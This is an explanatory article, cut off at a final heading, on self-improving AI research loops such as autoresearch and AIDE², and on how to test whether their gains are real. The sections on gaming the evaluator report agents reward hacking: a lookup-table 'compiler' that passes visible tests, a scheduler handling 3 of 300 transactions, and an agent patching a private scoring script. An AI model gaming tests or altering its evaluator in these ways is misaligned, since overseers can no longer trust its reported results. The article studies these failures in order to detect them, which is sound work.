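# Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents and the oversight of automated research loops

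## What a self-improving research loop is

A research loop is a cycle in which an AI agent proposes a change, runs an experiment, scores the result and uses the score to choose its next change. The agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, run code and keep acting until it reaches a goal or meets a stopping rule. People mostly use these loops for machine learning research, where an experiment is a piece of code that can be scored within minutes or hours, but also in other areas where results can be scored quickly, such as trading strategies. Some loops tune a small neural network and leave the agent unchanged, while others rewrite the agent. Loops that rewrite the agent have revived the old idea of recursive self-improvement, in which each improved version carries out the next round of improvement or becomes the basis for it.

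In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, leading to what Good called an intelligence explosion. Good did not give a mechanism, but Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed one in 2003. His Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites. It searches for proofs using a formal description of itself, its surroundings and the goal it must maximise. It rewrites its code only after proving that making the change now serves the goal better than searching further.

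That condition is very hard to meet in practice. Proofs are hard to find, and before looking for one, somebody would have to state as axioms what "a better coding agent" means and how a language model will behave after an edit to its instructions. Current systems run tests instead. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code, takes its name from Schmidhuber's design but doesn't require proofs. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), it checks each change by experiment and keeps an archive of varied agents from which later agents can be derived. Testing makes self-modification practical, but a bad change can pass a test by luck or for the wrong reason, and later rounds then build on it.

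### The autoresearch loop

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, published *autoresearch*, a loop small enough to describe in full. Its repository has three main files (Karpathy, 2026). The first prepares the data and holds the scoring code, and it stays fixed. The second is the training script, about 630 lines containing a small language model and everything needed to train it, and the agent may change anything in it. The third is a page of plain-English instructions, which the human edits.

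In each round, the agent edits the script and starts a training run, which stops after five minutes whatever the edit was. The scoring code then measures validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on. If the score is lower than the best so far, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. Otherwise, it reverts the edit and tries something else. This allows about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred a night. The fixed time makes changes comparable, since a larger model must score better despite completing fewer training steps. It also ties the results to the hardware, because a faster chip fits more training into five minutes.

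The repository's chart, which Tan reproduces in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, shows that the agent ran 83 experiments and kept the changes from 15. Most of the changes it kept were to settings, such as halving the batch size so that more steps fit into the run, or lengthening the wind-down of the learning rate. Karpathy also ran a private version on a 12-layer model from nanochat, the larger project that autoresearch condenses. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran 700 experiments over two days in that version and found 20 useful changes.

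The changes also worked on a 24-layer model. Karpathy reports in nanochat's *Leaderboard* that they reduced the time eight H100 chips need to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The time fell by 11 per cent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Because training is slightly random, Karpathy made five identical runs, which averaged 0.2690 on 22 evaluations, compared with 0.2565 for GPT-2.

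The gain held up when repeated and when moved to a larger model, but it was smaller than the previous improvement on the same leaderboard. Six days earlier, the record had dropped from about 2.76 hours to 2.02, mainly because a contributor had found a better training dataset. In the public version of autoresearch, the agent may not edit the file that specifies the data.

Karpathy reported in *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch*, a Hacker News thread opened by hopechong (2026), that a second round cut the time from 1.80 hours to 1.65. This time the agent had instructions to look for ideas in another fast-training project, and some of the changes that helped were new architecture code. Karpathy conceded that without more specific instructions, the agent seems to fall back on something like hyperparameter tuning, the search for good values of settings such as the learning rate.

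Software has done that kind of tuning for years under the name AutoML, and Kahn reports that some critics thought Karpathy had rediscovered part of it. Karpathy replied that the older methods are far weaker than a language model that writes arbitrary code and learns from its earlier experiments. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the autoresearch task. Each method started from a score of about 0.991 and ran three times with different random seeds, with 24 hours of training time per run. TPE, a standard statistical tuner that could adjust only 14 settings, averaged 0.9768. An agent free to edit the code averaged 0.9770 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.9814 with a smaller open model. TPE and the Opus agent effectively tied, since the difference between their averages is about a tenth of the spread between seeds.

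When Ferreira and colleagues confined the smaller model to the same 14 settings, it barely improved on its starting score, reaching 0.9904. The language model seems to be most useful when it is free to edit code. The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which a classical optimiser ran the search and Opus 4.6 could override its proposal on 30 per cent of trials. This comparison should be read cautiously because people chose the ranges for the 14 settings, the models date from early 2026, and a short training run with a few influential settings suits a classical optimiser about as well as any task could. Still, an agent can improve a model without doing anything that a classical optimiser could not do.

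### What a loop can change, and what people hold fixed

The agent in autoresearch is unchanged after an overnight run because, as Kahn points out, it adjusts a different and much smaller model than the one it runs on. Other loops modify the system that runs them, to varying degrees.

The simplest thing for a research loop to change is the agent's notes, such as lessons from failed attempts saved as text for it to read next time. Next is the harness, the code around the model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines the harness as whatever turns a bare model into an agent, including prompts, tool definitions, memory stores and stopping rules. Because these are all ordinary text and code, an agent that can edit code can edit its own harness, and a person can read the changes afterwards. A loop can also change the model's weights through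 further training, though a person can't read those changes in the same way. The system often produces some of the training data itself, so a loop can alter that too. The survey describes a system called A-Evolve-Training that chose both the data and the training recipes for a model with 30 billion parameters. It ran four rounds over several weeks with no person in the loop and placed 8th of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard.

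When the agent itself is being revised, there are two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop works on a task, such as training a small model. The outer loop rewrites the agent that runs the inner loop, and scores each rewrite by how well the inner loop then does. AIDE², a research agent that rewites itself, has this structure. This takes a lot of compute, because each score for the outer loop requires at least one full run of the inner loop.

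The evaluator is the code, test or judge that scores each candidate and so determines what the loop keeps. People usually keep the evaluator, the goal and the budget fixed, and in harness experiments they also keep the underlying model fixed. *AI4AI Survey* (2026), which covers hundreds of studies, finds that AI systems are increasingly good at planning, coding and experimentation, but that people still largely decide the goals and what counts as progress. More than two thirds of the self-improvement systems surveyed in *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) check their results against a closed target that a machine can verify.

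A fixed evaluator keeps scores comparable between rounds and rules out the easiest way to get a high score, which is to edit the test. Editing the test is one form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what people wanted it to measure. Reward hacking doesn't require any intent to cheat, and it can happen even when the test can't be edited. For example, the five-minute limit in autoresearch favours changes that make the model learn quickly at first, even if its progress would level off in a longer run. A commenter in the Hacker News thread raised this worry, and Karpathy's 24-layer runs, which last nearly two hours, partly address it.

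In a plainer case, A-Evolve-Training's candidates raised the internal development score to record highs while performance on the external target did not change. According to Chen and colleagues, the loop detected this divergence and began to count a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. It could do this because it had an external result for comparison, which many loops lack.

How much a loop can improve depends heavily on what scores its work. Chen and colleagues rank the options from most to least reliable: formal proof checkers, tests that execute code, learned judges such as another language model, and the model's own confidence. They observe that demonstrated self-improvement weakens in the same order, though they present this as a pattern in the literature and not as a measured law. In one experiment they cite, models from three providers criticised and revised their own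 work for ten rounds with no outside check. The amount of new information per round fell by 55 per cent, and the models ended up rewording what they had already written. Adding a single verification step in the third round was enough for them to start making progress again.

### Four claims in one word

"Self-improvement" can mean that a loop improves an artefact, that it improves the agent, that the improved agent runs the next round, or that each round gets easier or larger. People often treat evidence for one of these as proof of the next.

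A bit of notation helps to keep them apart. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write a round of improvement as

$$X_{k+1} = I_k(X_k;\, \Phi_k)$$

where $X_k$ is the thing under revision at round $k$, $\Phi_k$ is the feedback on it, and $I_k$ is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests, selects and applies changes.

In autoresearch, $X$ is a training script and $I$ never changes. If an artefact beats its starting point in runs or on data that were not used to choose it, that is enough to show that the loop improved it. The validation text in autoresearch does not meet this test, because every decision to keep or revert a change depends on it, but the repeated runs on the larger model come close.

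Showing that a loop has improved an agent requires $X$ to be the agent and the test to be on tasks that the search never used. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives the condition as $J(L') > J(L)$, where $L$ is the learner before the change, $L'$ is the learner after it, and $J$ measures performance. Both versions need the same underlying model and budget. Otherwise, a rewrite that simply makes more attempts at each problem will look like a cleverer agent.

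Whether the improved agent runs the next round depends partly on how the loop is set up, which can be checked from logs of which version proposed each change. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) uses this criterion to define recursive self-improvement, in which a system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the modifications, and uses the revised system for later work and later improvement. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* also requires that a kept change alter how the next improvement comes about. An edit that only changes how the agent formats its answers, for example, may not meet this requirement, because the new version can run the next round exactly as the old one did.

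*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes a control for testing whether the knowledge an improver has acquired affects what it produces. The control keeps the same improver, withholds only that knowledge, and compares the output with and without it. This is simple when the knowledge is in a prompt or a memory file, but requires a separate experimental design when training has put the knowledge into the weights.

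Testing Good's claim that each round gets easier or larger takes two measurements. The first is an ignition test, which gives the old and new improvers the same starting system and the same budget and compares the gains they produce. The second is the trend in gains from round to round. Liu and colleagues report that in a system called MetaRSI-v1, a revised improver outperformed the unrevised one, but the gain per term shrank with both. The revised improver added 7.2 points in the second term of improvement, compared with 4.9 for the unrevised one, and after five terms the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. A comparable test in AIDE² was too close to call.

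An agent's own score is a poor proxy for either measurement. Liu and colleagues cite work on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, another self-modifying coding agent, in which an agent's current score could diverge from how productive its descendants were.

The surveys define recursive self-improvement differently. Chen and colleagues classify improvement by how it is evaluated. It is bounded when the evaluator is fixed and external, and open-ended only when the system also revises the criteria or machinery of improvement with no fixed anchor outside itself. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they survey fall in the bounded category. Liu and colleagues ask whether the mechanism that produces changes has itself changed, and whether later rounds use the new one. An agent that rewrites its own improvement code but is scored on a fixed set of tests is therefore recursive by Liu and colleagues' standard and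 bounded by Chen and colleagues'. Most systems now called self-improving research agents either fit that description or do not meet Liu and colleagues' standard. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that nobody has yet shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

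## How to test whether a loop's gains are real

The log of a research loop nearly always shows progress, because the loop discards every change that fails to raise the score. Some of that progress may come from luck, extra compute, a weak baseline or a flaw in the scoring code. Researchers have a remedy for each of these problems, but an experiment that guards against one can still be distorted by another.

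### Luck in selection

Scores in a research loop are noisy. Training the same model twice with different random seeds gives slightly different results, and a test set is only a sample of the cases people care about. Suppose a loop tries 100 changes that have no effect, and their scores are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of the 100 scores will be, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the true value, so the loop will report a gain of about 0.025 that doesn't exist.

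Selection bias inflates the winner's score even when every individual score is unbiased, because the candidate with the highest score also tends to be the luckiest. The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 candidates to 3.2 for 1,000. It shrinks when the candidates really differ in quality, but it rarely disappears.

Scoring every candidate five times and averaging would cut the inflation in this example from 0.025 to about 0.011. Rerunning only the winner, with new seeds, usually takes less compute. The new scores weren't used to choose it, so on average they equal its true value. But new seeds only remove the luck of the training run. If the winner happens to suit the particular examples in the test set, its scores will still be inflated, and only testing on fresh data will show this.

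Luck does more damage in a loop than in a single choice, because each winner becomes the incumbent and later rounds build on it. Many loops are greedy, meaning they keep any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent. If such a loop rescores both versions, with noise of 0.01 in each score, it will keep a change with no effect half the time and a change that makes the agent worse by 0.005 about 36 per cent of the time.

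In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) let agents revise their own harnesses for 30 rounds on two question-answering benchmarks and one coding benchmark, using two different models. The loop used 200 validation examples to make its decisions, and another 300 examples were reserved for testing. Under the greedy rule, about 46 per cent of the accepted changes did not improve the agent, though that share is uncertain with 300 test examples. The overall gain was still real, since the greedy agents finished about 24 points above where they started, averaged over the six settings, but the loop's acceptance of a change was not reliable evidence that the change had helped.

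### Statistical acceptance gates

An acceptance gate is the rule that decides whether a candidate replaces the incumbent. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with a statistical test. The agent can use development data in any way to find a candidate. The system then freezes the candidate and sets the test's significance level before drawing fresh examples to compare the candidate with the incumbent. The system keeps the incumbent if the candidate fails the test.

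A run may contain hundreds of these tests, and at a level of 5 per cent each, some useless changes would get through. The gate therefore has an error budget $\delta$ for the whole run. One way to spend it is to give the $k$-th test the level

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the first test has a level of 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth about 0.00045. These levels add up to at most 0.05, however long the run, so the chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't help is at most 5 per cent. This bound holds only if the confirmation data are valid and the agent can't alter the gate.

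Wu and colleagues tried the gate on a small numerical problem where they knew the true quality of every option. A quick screening test on its own accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5 per cent of 2,000 simulated runs. With the gate, no run did, and the final result was slightly better, but the gate used about 8.9 times as many evaluations. When they tightened the problem's accuracy requirement, screening alone made no mistakes either, and the gate only added evaluations.

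They also used the gate while training an image classifier. The first proposed change gained 11.7 percentage points on the development data and 11.9 on the confirmation draws, so the gate accepted it. The second gained 0.43 points on the development data, so a greedy loop would have kept it too, but it lost 0.02 points on the confirmation draws.

The drawback is that small gains need a lot of evidence. Under Wu and colleagues' bound, a gain half as large needs about four times as many examples, and the levels get stricter as the run goes on. Gao and colleagues tested two versions of this gate with their 200 validation examples. One accepted nothing, which avoided false claims but also prevented any progress, and the other accepted three changes in 900 rounds.

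Looser gates guarantee less. *PACE* (2026) compares the candidate and the incumbent on the same examples, uses only those where one succeeds and the other fails, and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It limits the chance of error for each candidate, not for the whole run, so at a level of 5 per cent, 100 useless candidates could produce up to five false acceptances on average. TRUST, a gate from Gao and colleagues, instead limits the expected share of accepted changes that do serious harm. It reduced the share of accepted changes that didn't help to 2.8 per cent and ended with slightly larger gains than the greedy rule on average. Its formal guarantee is much weaker. With the settings they used, the expected share of accepted changes that lower the agent's score by 10 points or more is at most 30 per cent.

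### Using the same holdout again and again

Fresh data are expensive, so most loops score every round on the same validation set. This would be fairly safe if all the candidates were fixed in advance. For $k$ candidates and $n$ validation examples, with scores between 0 and 1, the probability that any score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ would be at most $2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$, so the likely error would grow only with the square root of $\log k$. This bound doesn't apply when each candidate depends on the scores of earlier ones, as it does in any research loop.

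For example, a contestant in a competition with 10,000 yes-or-no labels could submit 1,000 sets of random guesses. The best set will score about 51.6 per cent by luck. If the contestant then flips every answer in the sets that scored below half and takes a majority vote on each label, the combined entry will score about 60 per cent on that test set, but 50 per cent on any other. This is called adaptive overfitting, because the contestant has learned something about the test set but nothing about the problem.

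Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied the problem on Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions. Kaggle shows contestants a public leaderboard based on one part of the test set and decides the final ranking on another. Blum and Hardt showed that the public leaderboard's worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Their alternative reveals a new score only when an entry beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin. This can happen only a limited number of times, so the contestant learns little about the test set, and the worst-case error grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

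The same split works for research loops. The public score is the one the agent sees while it works, and the private score comes from data or tests it never sees. In AIDE², for example, the inner-loop agent works from public scores, and the outer loop accepts or rejects each rewrite on private ones. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a quarter of the graded rewrites the loop rejected had beaten the incumbent on the public score.

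A private score loses some of its value once a loop selects on it. The outer loop of AIDE² receives the private grades of earlier agents and picks the highest, so those grades are subject to selection bias and adaptive overfitting. The remedy is a third data set that neither the agent nor the selection rule has used. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) built a research agent this way at Meta. They gave the agent 80 per cent of the labelled data for training, scored the search on another 10 per cent, and used the last 10 per cent only to choose the final solution. A separate program calculated all the scores, whereas some earlier agents had reported their own.

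How much overfitting happens in practice is less clear than the theory suggests. Earlier work on AI research agents had found that choosing the final solution by its test score, which no contestant could do, would have raised the share of medals in Kaggle competitions by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gain is luck, because choosing by test score favours solutions that happened to do well on the test. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found that their agent kept improving for 72 hours when scoring was consistent, and concluded that noisy evaluation had caused most of what people had called overfitting.

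Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested this more directly in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. They ran research agents on eight datasets, for up to several hundred rounds each, and compared the validation scores with scores on a holdout set that the agents never saw. The two stayed close throughout. Agents did just as well when the only feedback was whether a model had beaten the best so far, which suggests that they weren't exploiting the exact scores. But when the researchers gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the holdout result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

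Bertran and colleagues also test for overfitting by summarising the agent's strategy in a short prompt and giving that prompt to a new agent, which has the training data but no access to the validation set. The new agent should be able to reproduce gains that came from a good strategy, but not gains that came from memorised answers. With prompts of up to 128 tokens, the test flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

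This is good news for loops that receive only scores, but it depends on the size of the validation set. Bertran and colleagues mostly used sets of between 5,000 and 50,000 examples. A score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 0.35 percentage points with 20,000 pass-or-fail examples, compared with 3.5 points with the 200 that Gao and colleagues used. Agent benchmarks tend to be small because each example is a long task. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) tested four systems on ALE-Bench, a set of optimisation problems from programming contests, and found that two of them overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems they attempted.

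### More compute passed off as a better method

An agent can also score higher by trying more often. In *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests agents on 75 Kaggle competitions, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 16.9 per cent with one attempt per competition and 34.1 per cent with eight. Giving the old and new versions of an agent the same budget rules this out, but the budget has to be measured in a suitable unit. Many papers on evolutionary search, in which a model repeatedly edits the best programs found so far, count the number of programs proposed. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) measured token use in 600 logged runs. Each evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, because the prompt included the current program and some of the earlier ones. Plain sampling, which asks the model for a new program from scratch, used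 about a sixth as many. A comparison at equal numbers of proposals therefore gave evolutionary search about six times the token budget.

When evolution and sampling used the same number of tokens, evolution beat sampling by 5 per cent or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on a geometry problem where long refinement helps, it won by 23 to 28 per cent. Equalising tokens reduced evolution's average advantage only from 9 per cent to 7, and evolution was still improving when the comparison ended. The largest claimed gain in the study disappeared because of a flaw in the scoring code, not because of the token correction.

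AIDE² sets its budget in dollars, covering both the agent's tokens and the cost of running its code. This is stricter than counting steps, because an agent that uses fewer tokens per step can afford more steps. The budget leaves out what the outer loop spent to find the better agent. That spending matters for judging whether the search was worth the money, but not whether the new agent is better.

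### New tasks and new domains

A rewritten agent may be tuned to the quirks of the tasks used to select it. For example, its harness might include a trick that helps with one type of table but not with other tasks. Private test data from the same tasks wouldn't reveal this, because the trick would work there too.

Srikanth and colleagues distinguish two kinds of generalisation. First-order generalisation means that an agent's solutions still perform well on the private data for the same task. Second-order generalisation means that the agent is also better on benchmarks that were not used to select it. They tested AIDE² on four such benchmarks. Three covered types of work that were also in the selection tasks, such as machine learning engineering. The fourth, improving a physics-based weather model, was unlike anything in the selection set.

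The two tests support different claims. Gains on new tasks of a familiar type show that the loop hasn't merely memorised its benchmark. Gains in a new domain give some reason to think that it has improved research ability more generally, although one domain is limited evidence, and a single benchmark may suit an agent by chance.

### Weak baselines

An improvement over the starting agent may be due more to that agent's weakness than to the loop. AIDE² started from a pared-down version of an older agent, so some of its gains could have come from rebuilding what its designers had removed. For this reason, Srikanth and colleagues also compared it with the production agent their company had developed over two years. Beating a good human-built agent on the same budget is much stronger evidence of real gains than beating the starting agent.

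The other comparison to look for is with plain repeated sampling. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary coding system, with two simpler methods on nine problems, at \$20 per result. Asking the model for independent solutions matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. Letting each attempt build on earlier ones, without the rest of the evolutionary system, matched or beat it on six.

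Other studies have found similar results. *FML-bench* (2026) tested six agents on 18 machine learning research tasks, and a simple greedy search nearly matched the best agent, which used a more elaborate tree search. Greedy search tended to do well where improvements were easy to find, and broader search did better where they were rare. On mathematical problems, *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* found that tuning the settings of one program from the middle of a run often matched the run's final result. These findings don't make elaborate loops useless, but they do mean that a high score is little evidence that the elaborate part produced it.

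### Gaming the evaluator

A high score on new data doesn't always mean good work, though everything so far has assumed it does. One task that Oved and colleagues examined required a program to schedule 300 database transactions. The best program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three, and the scorer accepted it. Rerunning the candidates and counting only those that scheduled every transaction reduced the advantage over sampling of the method that produced this program from 5.06 times to 1.02. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit. Fresh seeds and bigger samples would not have exposed it, because it worked every time.

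Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set out to measure this kind of failure in long coding projects. The benchmark has 30 tasks, from a JSON parser with about 1,500 lines of reference code to an operating system kernel with about 110,000. For each task, the agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, which check one feature at a time. A hidden set checks the same features in combination. In a database task, for instance, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test might need all three in one query. The specification already requires these combinations, so a correct program should pass both sets. The researchers measure reward hacking as

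$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}},$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests passed.

Nearly every agent came close to a perfect visible score, but the hidden scores were much lower, and the gap grew with code size. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. However, code size explained only about a fifth of the variation between runs ($R^2 = 0.21$).

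The most blatant case involved a C compiler. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and produced a "compiler" that looked up the answers. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search dropped it in favour of the table because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

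Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent built features that worked separately but not together, such as a database that passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Calling all of this reward hacking is a stretch, since some of it is unfinished engineering that the visible tests did not catch. A compiler that Claude built under human supervision, and that nobody had optimised for this benchmark, also had a gap of 14.5 points, mostly because it accepted invalid programs. The distinction between reward hacking and unfinished engineering may not matter much to someone deciding whether to trust a loop's score, because the visible score is too high in both cases.

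More search did not reliably close the gap. In an earlier study of GPU code by the same team, the share of tasks where the visible measurement improved but real performance didn't rose from 26.4 per cent after 10 steps to 57.8 per cent after 100. Adding visible tests of combined features cut the gap on a database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler. Asking the agent to review its work for signs of gaming after each apparent improvement reduced the rate on GPU code from 78.5 per cent to 59.1 per cent, but self-review raised it from 44.1 per cent to 64.8 per cent on programming-contest problems.

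Optimising an agent for longer doesn't always make it more prone to gaming its tests, and the later versions of AIDE² did so less than the first. Still, the safest course is to keep some tests hidden, make them resemble real use, and have a person or a separate program inspect the winning candidate. The evaluator can also change with the agent, but then scores are no longer comparable.

### The ignition test

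An agent can pass all of these checks and still be no better at improving agents. The ignition test checks for this by comparing two arms. The improved agent drives the outer loop in one arm, and the agent that produced it drives the loop in the other. Both arms have the same starting agent, tasks and budget. If the improved agent repeatedly reaches a better result, or the same result with less of the budget, it is better at improving agents.

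The test takes a lot of compute because every observation is a complete self-improvement run. Researchers can compare two finished agents by running both on a set of tasks a few times, but to compare them as improvers, they have to let each one propose a long series of new agents and run each of those on all the tasks. Srikanth and colleagues used two arms, with three runs per arm and 50 steps per run, for a total of 300 outer-loop steps. A thorough version would also test the final agent from every run on outside benchmarks.

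Noise adds to the difficulty, and it enters through the inner agent's search, the scoring of its solutions, and the outer loop's choices based on those scores. If the true difference between two improvers is half the standard deviation between runs, researchers would need about 64 runs per arm, by a common rule of thumb, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. At 50 steps per run, that is 6,400 steps across both arms. Three runs per arm would reliably detect only a very large difference, so the inconclusive result for AIDE² is weak evidence either way.

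### A checklist for published loops

1. How many candidates did the loop try, including failed and unreported runs? Did the researchers score the winner again with new seeds and new data?
2. Which scores did the agent see, and which did the selection rule use? Is there a test set that neither of them touched?
3. Did both sides have the same budget in tokens, dollars or computing time, including retries and failed attempts?
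4. Did the new version do better on tasks that played no part in selecting it? Were any of them from a different domain?
5. Did it beat a good human-built agent, and did it beat repeated sampling at the same cost?
6. Could the agent read or change the scoring code? Did anyone inspect the winning program or try it in realistic use?
7. How many times did the researchers repeat the whole loop? Ten tests of one final agent don't show that the loop would find such an agent again.
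8. If they claim that the agent has become better at improving itself, did they run an ignition test with enough runs to detect a plausible difference?

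## The AIDE² experiment: a research agent that rewrites itself

This section covers AIDE² in detail because more of the questions on that checklist can be answered for it than for most published loops. Weco AI, a startup that sells an automated code optimiser, announced the experiment in July 2026, and five of its staff published the full paper in September. Srikanth and colleagues let a loop rewrite a research agent for eight days with no human help. The resulting agent matched or beat one that Weco's engineers had developed over two years.

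### How the loop works

The experiment started from AIDE, a research agent that Weco had built for machine learning engineering. The researchers removed the parts specific to machine learning, so that the agent could work on any program with a measurable score, and called the result AIDE₀. AIDE₀ keeps a tree of programs, each an edit of its parent, and extends the tree by drafting a new approach, debugging a program that crashed or improving one that works. It always builds on the program with the highest score.

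AIDE² puts a second loop around this agent. Each round has four steps:

1. The outer agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, and rewrites the code of the incumbent.
2. The rewritten agent works on a fixed set of tasks. Some involve training a machine learning model, some are scheduling and routing puzzles of the kind set in programming contests, and some involve improving the harness of another agent. The agent sees a public score after each attempt, carries on until it has spent a fixed number of dollars, and then submits one solution per task.
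3. Separate code scores each submission on private data. The agent's grade is the average of these private scores, with every task counting equally. The researchers ran each task several times and averaged the results.

4. If the grade is higher than the incumbent's, by any margin, the new agent becomes the incumbent.

Running a candidate costs far more than writing one, so the researchers used an expensive model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, for the outer agent and a cheap one, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for the inner agent. On the selection tasks, Flash matched or slightly outperformed the more expensive models at the same budget. The models, tasks, budgets, acceptance rule and outer agent stayed the same throughout the run.

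The outer agent was Weco's human-built production agent, which shares its basic design with AIDE₀, and it wrote all 99 proposals in the main run. Each accepted rewrite became the code that the next round edited, but did none of the editing. The main run is therefore recursive self-improvement in the loose sense, where each version is the basis for the next. It doesn't meet the stricter standard of Liu and colleagues, which requires later rounds to use a changed improver. A rewritten agent took over the outer loop only in the ignition test.

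### The eight-day run

Seven of the 99 proposed rewrites beat the incumbent, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. They raised the agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778, while the human-built agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs with the same set-up accepted two and four rewrites, so the main run's success was not just luck, though it accepted the most rewrites of the three.

The grade itself is weak evidence that the final agent is better than the human-built one. Srikanth and colleagues describe gaps of 0.004 to 0.007 as small relative to the variation between runs. With noise of 0.01 in each grade, selection bias could account for most of the 0.029 lead, so only tests on other tasks can determine whether the final agent is better.

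### What changed inside the agent

The final agent, AIDE₈₅, searches differently. AIDE₀ tends to spend its whole budget refining descendants of one early draft. AIDE₈₅ writes drafts in five styles, including "conservative", "aggressive rewrite" and "ensemble", and each program inherits the style of its parent. At each step the agent picks a style and expands the best program that has it. In 70 per cent of steps it picks with UCB1, a standard rule for dividing tries between options that have done well and options it has hardly tested. In its usual form, UCB1 picks the option $i$ with the highest value of

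$$\bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the option's average score so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and $n$ is the total number of tries. The second term is large for neglected options, so the agent comes back to them now and then. In the other 30 per cent of steps it picks at random, with better odds for styles that have produced a high score. Every five steps it also takes the best program overall and tries to improve it in a different style, which gives it a way off a plateau without starting again.

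The second big change is to memory. AIDE₀ puts the code and output of every earlier attempt into each prompt, so its prompts keep growing, and some of its runs ended because the prompt no longer fitted in the model's context window. AIDE₈₅ includes only a short summary of the first and most recent programs. If at least 15 per cent of its programs have crashed, it also includes up to three recurring error messages as a warning. By the end of a run, its prompts were about 7 times shorter than AIDE₀'s on one outside benchmark and 40 to 50 times shorter on three others. Shorter prompts cost less, so the agent can make more attempts when its budget is set in dollars.

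The loop also added some safeguards. One is a line in every coding prompt telling the model that private data will decide its score and that it should prefer robust solutions. Another has the model try again if it returns almost no code. A third penalises candidates whose scores are far from the median of the top group, to avoid submitting a lucky one. When the researchers replayed this third rule over the outside benchmark runs, it never changed which program the agent submitted. It may be the same rule as the "statistical outlier removal" that Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a software company's account of the July announcement, lists among three defences the system built against reward hacking.

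The oddest change is a repair to the evaluator. The private scoring script for one task had a bug that made every test case fail whenever a single one did, and AIDE₈₅ includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system fixed the broken evaluation when it could have exploited the bug, but the patch also means that code written by the loop could affect how a private test was scored, which the design was supposed to prevent. A harmful patch might have got through the same way. The repair could also have raised the grade without making the agent better at research, because a patched agent keeps the marks for the cases it passes. Nobody knows how much of the gain came from this or any other single change, and the researchers say they can't tell which components drive the performance and which are leftovers from earlier steps.

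### What the loop rejected

Most of the rejected proposals concerned the search policy or which program to build on, and many resembled textbook methods. Splitting the search into separate populations that occasionally exchange programs scored 0.021 below the incumbent, and a tournament in which a language model compared programs in pairs scored 0.090 below it. The loop tried three versions of majority voting over several answers and kept none of them. In its notes, the outer agent blamed the cost, since every extra model call uses money that could have paid for another search step.

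These rejections are weak evidence about the methods, although Noqta describes them as the system doing empirical science. Each proposal was one implementation of an idea, graded on one set of tasks with a cheap model, against an incumbent whose grade may have been lucky. Several fell short of the incumbent by less than the noise in the grades. One that passed information about a program's descendants back up the tree scored 0.004 below the incumbent, and another run might have accepted it.

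### Results on outside benchmarks

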